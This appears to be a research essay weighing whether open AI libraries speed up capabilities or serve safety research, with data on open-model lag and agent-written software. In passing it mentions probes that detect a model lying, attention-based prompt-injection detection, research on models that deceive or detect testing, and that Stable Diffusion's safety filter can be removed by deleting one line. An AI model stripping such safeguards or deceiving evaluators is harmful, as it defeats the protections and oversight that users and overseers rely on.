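The case for holding back depends partly on how much sooner a contribution brings a given capability and whether others would have made the contribution anyway. Both are empirical questions, as are the share of a library's users who work on safety and the amount of time regained later. Christiano's figure of half a day for the time regained is only a guess.

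The probability of a catastrophe and the right value of X are judgments about risk. The amount of safety research that has to happen in sequence is also a judgment for now, since nobody can measure it before the research is done. Two people could therefore agree that publishing a kernel would bring dangerous AI forward by one day and still disagree about whether to publish it. Someone who thinks safety research will finish decades before dangerous AI arrives, or decades after, has little reason to care about one day, while someone who expects the two to happen at nearly the same time has a strong reason to hold the kernel back.

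## The view that shared libraries serve safety

Safety researchers outside the large companies use the same free libraries as everyone else, so an organization that stops contributing to them may slow safety research too. People who defend open AI also argue that many users find and fix more bugs than one company could, that wide access keeps a few companies from controlling the technology, and that researchers shouldn't need a company's permission to study it. Most of these people are defending open-weight models, and their arguments apply only partly to libraries.

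### Looking inside a running model

Some safety research only requires sending questions to a model and reading the answers, but other work requires access to the model's activations. For example, researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to tell from the activations whether a model is lying. They also change the activations to alter the model's behavior, which is called steering. Companies that sell access to closed models don't normally allow either, so outside researchers turn to open-weight models and free software.

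Most tools for studying models' internals are built around Hugging Face models, according to a post by vLLM (2026), so they usually rely on the Transformers library and PyTorch. These tools have made the work easier. Analyzing activations used to take advanced expertise, according to Nakauchi's *Survey of tools for mechanistic interpretability of transformer language models* (2026). *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (2025) describes a toolkit that extracts any layer's output from 16 models that handle both images and text, so researchers don't have to write separate code for each model.

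Newer tools work inside vLLM. IBM Research's *vLLM Hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026) can record or change a model's internal states while vLLM generates text. One demonstration in its slides uses attention to detect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text a model reads. Another plugin, *vLLM-Lens*, supports probes and steering and works with Inspect, a framework for testing models. In its developers' tests on a single chip, it was 8 to 44 times faster than the alternatives, though they expect a planned version of nnsight, a rival tool, to match its speed.

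At those speeds, an experiment that takes one hour with vLLM-Lens would take 8 to 44 hours with the slower tools. If the chip costs $2 an hour, the bill rises from $2 to between $16 and $88. A researcher could afford that once, but probably not for hundreds of experiments.

Slow tools may not work at all on the largest models. DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up 685 gigabytes at 8 bits each, and a server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of memory, so a researcher needs software that can split the model over several servers. vLLM-Lens is the only interpretability tool its developers know of that supports all four common ways of splitting a model, and they could build on code that vLLM already had.

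This is good evidence that some safety research depends on a fast, modern engine, but weaker evidence that safety researchers need the engine to get faster. A kernel that lets vLLM process 20% more tokens per second would cut the one-hour experiment to 50 minutes, which is convenient but unlikely to change what anyone can study.

Faster kernels can even hinder researchers. FlashAttention never writes out the full table of attention scores, which researchers may want to use to detect hallucinations or notice that a model has drifted from its task. The vLLM project calls the structure "hidden by design" and offers a plugin, glassbox, that extracts signals from attention while the engine runs. Saving the whole table would be impractical because, for a text of 8,192 tokens and a model with 80 layers of 64 heads, it would take about 690 gigabytes at two bytes per score. An organization that cares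 only about safety could therefore write plugins like glassbox and leave the faster kernels to chipmakers.

Safety researchers are also a small share of the people a general improvement helps. Hobbhahn and Räuker's *How harmful are improvements in AI* found 533 papers from 2021 with safety keywords, against about 35,000 on AI or machine learning. That is about 1.5%, although keywords are a rough way to count.

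A small team may still gain much more from a free library than a company that could write its own. Suppose 100 teams use a library, and two of them work on safety. The library saves each safety team six months and each of the others one week. The safety teams save 12 months in total, and the others save about 23. Whether that is a good trade depends on the value someone gives to X in Christiano's formula.

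### EleutherAI's argument and its critics

EleutherAI, now a nonprofit research institute, began in July 2020 as an online group that wanted to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3 and publish the result. Its members presented this as a way to help safety research. Connor Leahy, a founder, told VentureBeat in *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3* that he wanted academics to have access "instead of having everything locked inside industry labs". Stella Biderman, who later led the institute, said in a statement to the US Senate that the founders felt OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-3 had held back research on its capabilities, limitations and biases.

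EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* (2021) gives the full argument. Some abilities appear only in large models, and researchers who want to understand how a model works need its parameters. GPT-3 already existed and had not caused a catastrophe, so models of that size seemed safe enough to study before more dangerous ones arrived. Withholding a copy would achieve little, because "most (>99%) of the damage" had come from the GPT-3 paper, which showed how simple the method was and so let well-funded developers build their own. But EleutherAI would not have released a model of unprecedented size, because nobody could know what it might do.

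Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) repeated much of this case in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, when they released a 20-billion-parameter model. They expected the release to help mainly people with little money, because the organizations doing the most to advance capabilities already had stronger models. They also listed seven earlier papers that public models had made possible, including one on how to find and edit the facts stored in a model.

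Critics worried about what Hobbhahn and Räuker call "accidental acceleration". In the discussion of their post, someone from EleutherAI argued that its models were too far behind the frontier to add much to capabilities. A commenter agreed that the models helped safety research, but replied that researchers with no interest in safety could use them too. The commenter also asked how far people should go in opening up closed models for the sake of alignment research.

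EleutherAI could fairly argue that its own models were too far behind the best closed ones to matter. That argument is much weaker for today's libraries. vLLM's developers can't make it, because vLLM has nearly matched DeepSeek's own engine on one model. The leading laboratories may gain little from vLLM if they have better engines of their own, but a laboratory that is behind them and has no such engine could gain a lot.

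Black and colleagues also call the implementation of a large model "very fungible", since many groups had built one. If that is right, withholding a library would not delay a capable follower for long. But the volunteers trained their model with software built on free code from NVIDIA and Microsoft. They succeeded partly because of these libraries, so their success is poor evidence that followers could manage without them.

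EleutherAI now counts more than 200 research papers, and its current work includes studies of deception and of models that can detect when they are being tested. It also develops safeguards that still work after someone downloads a model and trains it further, which is called fine-tuning. The institute has clearly produced safety research, although the need for such safeguards comes largely from the practice of publishing models' parameters.

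### Finding bugs and spreading fixes

If 20 research groups each write their own training software, they may each spend a week finding the same mistake. If they share a library, one group can find it and the other 19 only have to update. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, apply the old open-source saying "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" to research done in public.

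This argument fits libraries better than models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) explains that developers can usually fix a software flaw completely and send out the fix in an automatic update. With a model, they may not know what causes the dangerous behavior, and retraining may reduce it without removing it. Users may also refuse a safer version if it no longer does something they want.

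Even with ordinary software, fixes often fail to reach people. Seger and colleagues report that developers who build on open-source code fail to install updates more often than not. Some don't know they are running an old version, and others find that the new one doesn't work with the rest of their software.

The number of people checking the code also varies a lot. vLLM has about 50 core developers, while OpenBLAS had two maintainers. And some safety problems don't look like bugs. A user who checked only that an engine's answers were sensible would probably have missed the effect on safeguards that Pape and colleagues found.

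A slower library with equally attentive users would get the same scrutiny. But most users choose faster libraries, so a safety group that builds its own slow alternative would have to find most of the bugs itself.

### Open software and open models

Seger and colleagues conclude that publishing code has brought "substantial net benefits" for most software and for most AI development so far. They argue that some future models may be different because they could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and nobody can withdraw a model after release. They recommend that developers assess such risks before releasing a model and keep some models closed, at least initially.

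Libraries mostly belong on the software side of this distinction, but they affect what people can do with a dangerous model. Seger and colleagues mention that a user could turn off the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of the code that runs it. The filter was part of this code, so anyone who could edit the code could remove it. The developers of an open inference engine similarly can't force users to keep a filter.

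Withholding the code would not have solved this problem because, as Seger and colleagues note, other developers can easily write basic code to run a model, or have a language model write it. An engine like vLLM is much harder to replace, but it mostly adds speed and scale, which matter more for some kinds of misuse than for others. Seger and colleagues estimated that a 750-word prompt to Llama 2's largest version cost between 0.2 and 6 cents to run. A million such prompts would cost a scammer $2,000 to $60,000, and an engine twice as fast would halve that. Someone looking for a single flaw in a power company's network might need only a few prompts and would save very little.

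Their conclusion about software also doesn't show that speeding up AI is good. They count faster progress in capabilities as a benefit only if the good it produces outweighs the added risk. A library could therefore have a good record as software and still not meet that condition.

### Keeping power out of a few hands

EleutherAI says that decisions about AI should not belong only to "the employees of a handful of companies" that build it for profit. Black and colleagues think companies and governments that can afford to train large models are far more likely to do large-scale harm than a random individual is.

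*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, applies this argument to regulation. It warns of "digital feudalism", in which small businesses and public agencies rent essential technology from a few firms and can't inspect or change it. Licensing and liability rules would favor closed models, because their owners can monitor how customers use them and cut off access. The commentary proposes that governments allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only on solid evidence of a risk that less burdensome measures can't control. It would still accept a requirement for outside testing before release.

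Part of that case relies on the claim that even the best models gave criminals and terrorists only negligible help. The commentary appeared in August 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since. The point about dependence on a few firms doesn't require that claim.

The argument applies even to libraries that few safety researchers use, but it requires the libraries to be efficient. Suppose a leading company can process a million tokens for $0.20, while a challenger with slow software spends $0.80. The challenger will struggle to win customers even if its model is just as good. A free engine that cuts its cost to $0.25 would give it a chance to compete.

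If a shared library helps a challenger catch up six months sooner, people who think shared libraries serve safety see healthier competition, while supporters of restraint see added pressure to race. The two sides could agree on the size of the effect and still disagree about whether a few powerful companies are more dangerous than a larger number of developers who may find it harder to agree to slow down.

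Software also can't remove the other barriers to competition. In 2023, Seger and colleagues expected the computing cost of a leading model to rise to between $1 billion and $10 billion in the coming years. A library that doubled utilization would cut a $1 billion run to $500 million, which is still far beyond a university's budget. The library would do much more for a large company that is behind its competitors than for the public.

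Sharing code can even strengthen the company that shares it. Seger and colleagues point out that the company can use outsiders' improvements in its own products and hire people who already know its tools, as Meta does with PyTorch. Open code does a lot to let more people build AI but very little to give the public a say in how companies use it, which Seger and colleagues treat as a separate matter.

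### Research without a company's permission

A company can let outside researchers study its closed model and still steer their work. Seger and colleagues discuss "independence by permissions", in which researchers do careful, honest work but can study only what the company lets them see. They cite a group that wanted to measure the effect of training a model to follow instructions. The group left two of OpenAI's models out of one comparison because it couldn't tell whether that training was the only difference between them.

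An open-source license lets researchers read a library's code, change it and publish what they find without asking permission. But the license doesn't give them access to closed models, so they can do independent work only on models whose parameters are available.

Safety researchers also need chips and access to models. A Brookings essay on safety research in Africa cites a survey of data scientists on the continent, in which only 1% had their own GPUs on site and 4% paid for cloud access. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or free services with strict limits. The essay also quotes an African safety researcher who met with skepticism when he asked developers for access to their models.

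Software that saves memory can determine what researchers like these are able to study. Black and colleagues reported that their 20-billion-parameter model ran most economically on two high-end gaming cards or one workstation card. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 would shrink the parameters from 40 gigabytes to about 10, which would fit on a single gaming card. By contrast, a speedup for a rack of NVIDIA's newest chips would not help someone working on a laptop.

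Tan and colleagues think governments should pay for what open source leaves out, which is running, adapting and maintaining the models, and that public institutions should host them. Their example is the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States, a shared service that lets researchers read and change the internals of open-weight models without running their own hardware. France supported the open model BLOOM and let its developers train it on a public supercomputer. US national laboratories use GPT-NeoX, EleutherAI's training library, and have given it some support.

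Although the market already offers cheap access to many models, Tan and colleagues argue that "access is not governance", because a company can change its terms or stop releasing models whenever it likes. They acknowledge that public projects can be slow and that special interests can capture them, but point to successes such as GPS and the physics laboratory CERN. The French grant for scikit-learn is a less encouraging precedent, because its delays and political conditions show that public funding can leave researchers dependent on officials instead of companies.

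Public funding could also make the subsidy to AI capability larger. Tan and colleagues themselves note that Meta and other companies would benefit if the public paid to run open models, because cheaper inference makes the products built on top more valuable. A government mainly interested in helping safety research could limit this effect by funding shared machines for researchers, tools for inspecting models, and tests of how engines affect safeguards. It would have less reason to pay for faster kernels, which chipmakers already fund.

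## The view that followers would catch up anyway

Free libraries may not do much to help followers catch up, although both sides of the argument over contributing assume they help. A follower may be short of chips rather than code, and it can learn a lot from its rivals' papers and models. It may also be able to write its own software, especially now that AI agents can do much of the work. If so, publishing a faster kernel instead of withholding it makes little difference to how soon followers catch up.

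### Chips, data and people

Suppose a leading laboratory trains on 100,000 chips and a follower has 2,000 of the same kind. A free library that doubles the follower's utilization is equivalent to adding 2,000 chips, but the leader still has 25 times as much usable computing power. Renting 2,000 chips for three months at $2 per chip per hour costs about $9 million, which is roughly the most the library could save a follower who is able to rent them.

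The library is worth more to a follower that can't get more chips at any price, for instance because of export controls. For that follower, better software saves time as well as money.

Followers also need good data and experienced staff, which no library supplies. This makes it plausible that code accounts for only a small part of a real follower's lag, but it doesn't show how much.

### When a spending gap stops mattering

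A follower that can never match the leader's spending might still catch up in the ways that count. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a developer on a fixed budget with one whose spending grows every year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so the fixed budget buys a times as much effective computing power each year. The leader's grows by a larger factor, b, because it also spends more. If both start at C₀ and P is some measure of performance, the gap after t years is

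P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if this gap always shrinks to zero eventually, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Any measure with an upper limit is meek. Test scores, for example, can't exceed 100%, so both developers end up near the top. Measures without a limit are nearly always mighty. If performance rises with log C, the gap is t(log b − log a), which grows every year. Even if performance rises extremely slowly, with log(log C), the gap settles at a positive constant.

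Two models can look close on one measure and far apart on another. Suppose a model has to get every step of a many-step task right. If it makes an error on a share ε of steps, the longest task it can finish half the time has about 0.69/ε steps, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. The table below assumes that both developers' models start with a 20% error rate, and that in each period the follower's effective compute grows 90-fold and the leader's 8,100-fold.

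| Period | Follower's success per step | Leader's success per step | Follower's longest task | Leader's longest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 80% | 3 steps | 3 steps |
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 7 steps | 14 steps |
| 2 | 95% | 98.8% | 14 steps | 55 steps |
| 3 | 97.5% | 99.7% | 27 steps | 221 steps |

The gap in success per step falls from 5 points to about 2, while the leader's advantage in task length grows from twofold to eightfold. Which measure matters depends on the user. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers. One checks an agent's code every few hours, so a cheaper model will eventually be good enough. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task and will keep paying for the best model.

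The follower's lag in time grows on both measures. The follower reaches the leader's period-1 level in period 2, but doesn't reach the leader's period-2 level until period 4. A narrowing gap in test scores therefore means that being late is less of a disadvantage, not that the follower is catching up in time.

By the same formula, a library that doubles a follower's effective compute lowers the follower's error rate by only about 10%. But on the estimate Carlsmith uses, that doubling saves the follower about eight months.

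Free libraries also help the follower improve in this model. Fogelson and colleagues assume that everyone benefits from better algorithms, but acknowledge that leading companies may keep some improvements to themselves. If companies shared less of their progress, the factor a would fall and convergence would take longer, though it would still happen eventually on a meek measure as long as some sharing continued.

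For some dangerous capabilities, such as reliably helping someone reproduce a software flaw, most of the harm may come once a model passes a fixed threshold. If so, followers would eventually cross it, and controls on chips would only delay them. A free library has the opposite effect, letting followers cross the threshold sooner than they otherwise would.

A few months can still decide who earns money from a model. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can switch models by changing one line of text. The typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue in the twelve weeks after its launch period, and about four fifths of that loss went to newer models from rivals. Customers with long contracts probably switch more slowly. The market was also growing so fast that the typical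 model's revenue was only 8% lower after a year. Even so, arriving eight months earlier greatly changes the share of the market a follower can compete for.

### Papers and distillation

Followers learn a great deal from seeing what worked. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in which a leading laboratory makes an advance, and others work out what it did and reproduce it. They found that open models took about half as long to catch up in each new era of AI as in the one before, and they write that "nothing stays secret forever". Their explanation doesn't depend on free libraries, but the libraries also improved a lot over the same years, so the trend can't show whether imitation or better libraries mattered more.

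Cloutier and colleagues say that secrets are even harder to keep because of distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. They don't estimate how much of the catching up distillation explains, and outsiders rarely know what a company trained its models on.

DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model gives some idea of how strong the effect can be. DeepSeek trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The copy that learned by reinforcement learning from its own attempts solved 47% of the problems from a hard math competition, while the copy that learned from about 800,000 examples, which DeepSeek had prepared mostly with R1, solved 73%. A follower copying a rival's closed model would probably gain less, because the rival can hide the model's reasoning and block suspicious accounts.

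Distillation can also be cheap enough that the efficiency of the inference engine hardly matters. If each of the 800,000 examples had 5,000 tokens, the whole set would have 4 billion. Generating it at $10 per million tokens would cost $40,000, and an engine twice as fast would save at most $20,000, which is very little for a company that trains large models.

A follower still needs software to train on the copied answers, and to use the ideas in published papers. The update rules for FlashAttention fit on three lines, but writing a kernel that runs them at full speed takes a specialist. Published ideas and free code therefore make each other more valuable, and a study that credited all of the catching up to ideas would leave out the contribution of the code that made them usable.

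### In-house systems

Several serious competitors have written their own training software. DeepSeek trained V3 with its own framework, HAI-LLM. In 2024, ByteDance described its system, MegaScale, which trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 chips at 55% utilization, about a third higher than ByteDance got with Megatron-LM.

For a company that can write its own replacement, a free library is worth at most the cost of that replacement and any delay while engineers write it. Twenty engineers at $500,000 a year cost $10 million, or 1% of a $1 billion training run. A university or a small company can't spend $10 million on software, so it depends on the library much more.

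Still, in-house systems usually contain a lot of free code. ByteDance built MegaScale on top of Megatron-LM, and DeepSeek started its inference engine from vLLM. These companies could probably have managed without new releases of the libraries, but it is much less clear how long they would have taken to build their systems without any free library to start from.

### Software written by AI agents

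AI agents could let small teams build software that only rich companies could build before. In 2026, Jarred Sumner rewrote Bun, a program for running JavaScript, in Rust. He reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had about 535,000 lines and that the job took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. According to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), the engineer who led the work said the AI cost about $120,000 and thought the rebuild would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

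*PithTrain* (2026) counts 149,000 lines of code in Megatron-LM, so agents working at Sumner's pace could rewrite it in about three days. But a training library also has to be fast, and its bugs may show up only after thousands of training steps.

*VibeTensor* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) describes the first attempt to have AI agents write a whole framework, a smaller counterpart to PyTorch that they built in about two months at NVIDIA. People set the goals but did not review individual changes. The framework trained three small models but took 1.7 to 6.2 times as long as PyTorch. This was partly because of a lock that let only one gradient calculation run at a time. The lock was a reasonable way to prevent errors, but it left fast kernels idle.

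Eight months later, agents outperformed human-written libraries in *ForgeTrain* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They wrote a separate training program for each of seven combinations of model and chip. The agents first had to reproduce an existing library's results bit for bit. Then they could change anything that made training faster, but the system kept a change only if a real training run confirmed that the model learned as well as before. All seven programs achieved higher utilization than the library they replaced, by 4.7% to 33.2%. A 33.2% improvement would raise utilization from 40% to about 53%.

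He and colleagues attribute the gain to what they call the "generality tax". Megatron-LM has to support many models and chips, so a common multiplication passes through seven layers of Python code before it reaches the kernel. A program written for one model can call the kernel directly. Their long training tests covered only three small models, the largest with a billion parameters, so the results don't show that agents can write software for the largest runs.

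Agents have written complete inference engines too. *VibeServe* (Kamahori, Li and colleagues, 2026) used one group of agents to plan and others to write code, check its answers and measure its speed. After 25 hours, the resulting engine matched vLLM's throughput for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on an H100. The work would have cost about $744 at list prices, including $41 for chip time. That is about the cost of three hours of work by an engineer who costs $500,000 a year.

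VibeServe's advantage was larger where the free engines had gaps. SGLang could not run a 397-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on four of AMD's MI300A chips without changes. The agents' engine processed 2,242 tokens per second, compared with 1,637 for a version of SGLang that agents had spent the same 105 hours adapting and improving. That project cost a few thousand dollars. However, each engine suits only one combination of model, chip and use. Kamahori and colleagues tested the engines only on single machines and did not measure how hard they would be to maintain.

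Agents also write kernels for the free libraries. Simpson (2026), in *vLLM Singapore Meetup*, reports a November 2026 talk by Jie Fang of NVIDIA about the company's workstation chips. In January, the kernel library FlashInfer had specialized kernels for these chips in none of 17 feature categories. By October it had them in 14, and proposed code changes for the chips had risen from 6 a month to 121. Coding agents helped, though the talk doesn't separate their work from the engineers'. Fast kernels also help only if the engine chooses them, and a one-line fix to that choice raised throughput by 17.7%.

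Other results suggest that agents can compete with specialists on individual kernels. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a University of Washington team won a first, a second and a third prize at a kernel-writing contest in May 2026 without writing or editing any of the code by hand. Together AI reports in *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* that kernels from its agents ran a Llama model with only a billion parameters 28% faster than the ones its engineers had written. Together AI sells the service that uses these agents.

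### Agents that start from open code

Nearly all these successes used free software. The agents built by He and colleagues needed Megatron-LM or MindSpeed, a library for Huawei's chips, as a reference for correct training. VibeServe's agents began with an empty folder but could consult notes that drew on the code of vLLM, SGLang and similar engines. When Kamahori and colleagues removed the notes, throughput stalled at 1,100 tokens per second, about a tenth of what the full system achieved. The agents rediscovered some standard techniques but spent much of their time on small adjustments.

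The same happened with two codebreaking records in September 2026. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) describes how engineers used AI agents to factor an 862-bit number and then an 896-bit one. The public record had been 829 bits since 2020. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs.

Given a free choice, agents usually pick an existing library. *InferenceBench* (2026) gave 15 agents, each pairing a model with a coding tool, two hours to make a language model run as fast as possible on one H100. They could write an engine from scratch, but they submitted vLLM in 169 of 180 runs. The best agent made the model run 8.1 times as fast as a simple PyTorch program, compared with 4.1 times for vLLM's default settings. An ordinary automatic search through vLLM's settings reached 11.5 times. Newer agents with more time would probably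 do better, since these dated from spring 2026 or earlier and had two hours, compared with 25 for VibeServe.

Agents still struggle to extend large AI systems without such help. *InfraDev* (2026) tested six agents on tasks in training, inference and reinforcement-learning software, with one attempt and 2.5 hours for each task. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, completed 38.9%. All six completed only one of the ten inference tasks.

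Developers are also changing free libraries to suit agents. PithTrain is a compact training library that agents can read and modify with less effort, and it is about as fast as the established ones. *FlashInfer-Bench* takes its test cases from real use of inference engines and ranks agents' kernels on a public leaderboard. Agents get examples and tests from the libraries, and their best work can go back into them.

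### What cheap software does to the subsidy

The follower in the earlier example would need four months to write its own training software. If agents could write it in two weeks without any open code, a free library would save the follower at most two weeks. The subsidy would be worth little more than the price of the agents' work, and withholding a kernel would achieve almost nothing.

If agents need open code to work that fast, the code still saves the follower about three and a half months. But most of that saving comes from code that is already public. A new kernel adds less, because an agent can start from the last public version and look for the same speedup itself. VibeServe did poorly without its notes, which suggests that contributions containing a new idea are an exception, since agents may not find the idea on their own.

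Agents could also make the subsidy larger. If thousands of users ask agents to speed up vLLM and share the results, every follower gets all the improvements for free. Checking the improvements would then be the bottleneck, and it already takes maintainers a lot of time. An organization could add more to the subsidy by paying for reviewers and tests than by writing another kernel.

Agents might instead help the leaders most. Anyone can rent the best public models, but the leading laboratories also have stronger, unreleased ones. In InfraDev's tests, GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from China, completed 25.0% of the tasks, so a follower that had to rely on it would get less help than a customer of OpenAI. If the leaders' agents improve private software faster than everyone else's agents improve the free libraries, infrastructure lag will grow. Followers could then fall further behind even as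 their own software improves, and they would gain more than they would now from a public contribution that matched the leaders' private work.

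## How much the libraries shorten the follower lag

In 2026 the best open-weight models were between two and eight months behind the best closed ones, depending on who measured the lag and how. Free libraries probably help keep the lag that short, but none of the measurements shows how much.

### Measured lags

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding when a closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a set of tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did this for general ability, and Barry did it for Epoch AI's cybersecurity tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have also published estimates, AISI's in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Raschka (2026) gives the most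 recent figure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

| Source | Date | Models tested | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyberattacks | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
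| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |

The average gap on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A single model's score is quite uncertain, though. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159. GPT-5, released eight months earlier, scored 150, and GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 158. Taken alone, Kimi's score is consistent with a lag of anywhere from zero to about eight months, although some of the uncertainty probably affects all the models alike.

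CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On the scale it uses to report them, 200 points mean three times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

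On AISI's 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also had it try to break into simulated networks on its own. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

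All these comparisons leave out followers with closed models. Meta's Muse Spark, for instance, scored about the same on Epoch AI's index in April 2026 as Claude Opus 4.6 had two months earlier.

### Why the figures disagree

The choice of tests matters a great deal. On the tests that DeepSeek reported for V4 Pro, the model was about as good as closed models released two months earlier. AISI put it five months behind on short hacking tasks, and CAISI put it eight months behind overall. Some of CAISI's results show where the difference comes from:

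| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (translating programs, unpublished) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

V4 Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6 on the science questions but did much worse on the tests that developers can't freely download. Developers can prepare for a public test on purpose, or by accident if its questions end up in their training data. But the science test leaves little room for a gap, because all three models get at least 90% of it right. CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance, so it did not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions to check that a badly configured engine wasn't holding the model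 back.

The measured lag also depends on when it is measured. Moonshot published the parameters of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on November 4, and Raschka found that the model matched a closed one released 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. If Moonshot or a rival took four months to release one, the lag would climb from 64 days to about 184 and average about four months. Raschka's 64 days and Epoch AI's four months could therefore describe much the same situation.

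The figures also show only how long ago the leading models reached the level of ability that followers have now. Followers may take a different amount of time to match today's best models. According to AISI, two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen. AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. Barry's longer lag in October may partly reflect the jumps.

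The estimates also differ on whether the gap is widening or narrowing. Epoch AI had earlier put the general lag at three months, so on its index the gap has widened slightly. AISI found that the gap in hacking narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. Cloutier and colleagues found that followers caught up faster in each new era, which also points to a narrowing gap.

The best American open-weight model in Raschka's data, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in December, almost twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon can use the same free libraries as Moonshot, and it rents out AI chips, so something else must account for most of the three-month difference, perhaps experience, data or how much each company cared about having a leading open model.

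### Models that nobody outside has seen

The measurements date a capability from a model's release, but the developer may have had that capability for months. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and the leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they release.

The lag between two developers actually having a capability is

measured lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

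where holding time is how long each keeps a model before releasing it. Suppose the leader had used its model internally for 90 days, and the follower published 30 days after finishing. A measured lag of 64 days would then be a true lag of 124.

Leaders probably hold models longer before release than followers do, because they have more to test for and can use a stronger model in their own research while customers buy the previous one. Followers attract users by publishing quickly. If so, the true lag is longer than the measured one, and the difference grows when leaders become more cautious about releases. Models that the leader never releases don't appear in the measurements.

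Followers have holding times too. When AISI published its results, it was still waiting for Moonshot to publish the parameters of Kimi K3, which Moonshot had announced for the end of July. Raschka's method counts from the day the parameters become public, so it makes a developer that publishes them after a delay look later than it was.

### What DeepSeek took from the libraries and gave back

Infrastructure lag is easiest to trace at DeepSeek, which has described what it took from free software and published much of what it built. In April 2025, it posted *The Path to Open-Sourcing the DeepSeek Inference Engine* in its open-infra-index repository, stating that its training framework relied on PyTorch and that its inference engine had started as a copy of vLLM more than a year before. It called both libraries "instrumental in accelerating the training and deployment of DeepSeek models". This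 is direct testimony that the libraries sped up one of the strongest followers, but it comes from a note of thanks and doesn't estimate how many months they saved.

DeepSeek considered publishing the whole engine but decided against it for three reasons. The engineers had changed the code so much for DeepSeek's own models that others would struggle to extend it. The engine also depended on the company's internal tools for managing its machines, and the team was too small to maintain a large public project. DeepSeek chose instead to publish useful parts separately and share its designs with existing projects.

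DeepSeek had already released several such parts in early 2025, including DeepGEMM; DeepEP, which moves tokens between experts on different chips; and EPLB, which evens out the load among chips. It had also described its serving system and published detailed timings.

The SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (May 5, 2025) describes how SGLang's developers used all this to copy the system. They used 96 H100 chips in 12 servers. With prompts of 2,000 tokens, each server could process 52,300 input tokens per second or generate 22,300 output tokens per second. The output speed was 5.2 times that of SGLang's older way of splitting the model.

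SGLang came within 5.6% of DeepSeek's published timings on input and within 6.6% on output. However, the input comparison assumed a perfectly even load. For the output comparison, the SGLang team used half as many servers as DeepSeek and simulated the effects of speculative decoding instead of running it.

The team put the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged. This estimate is based on $2 per chip per hour for the servers that generate output and excludes the cost of the servers that process prompts.

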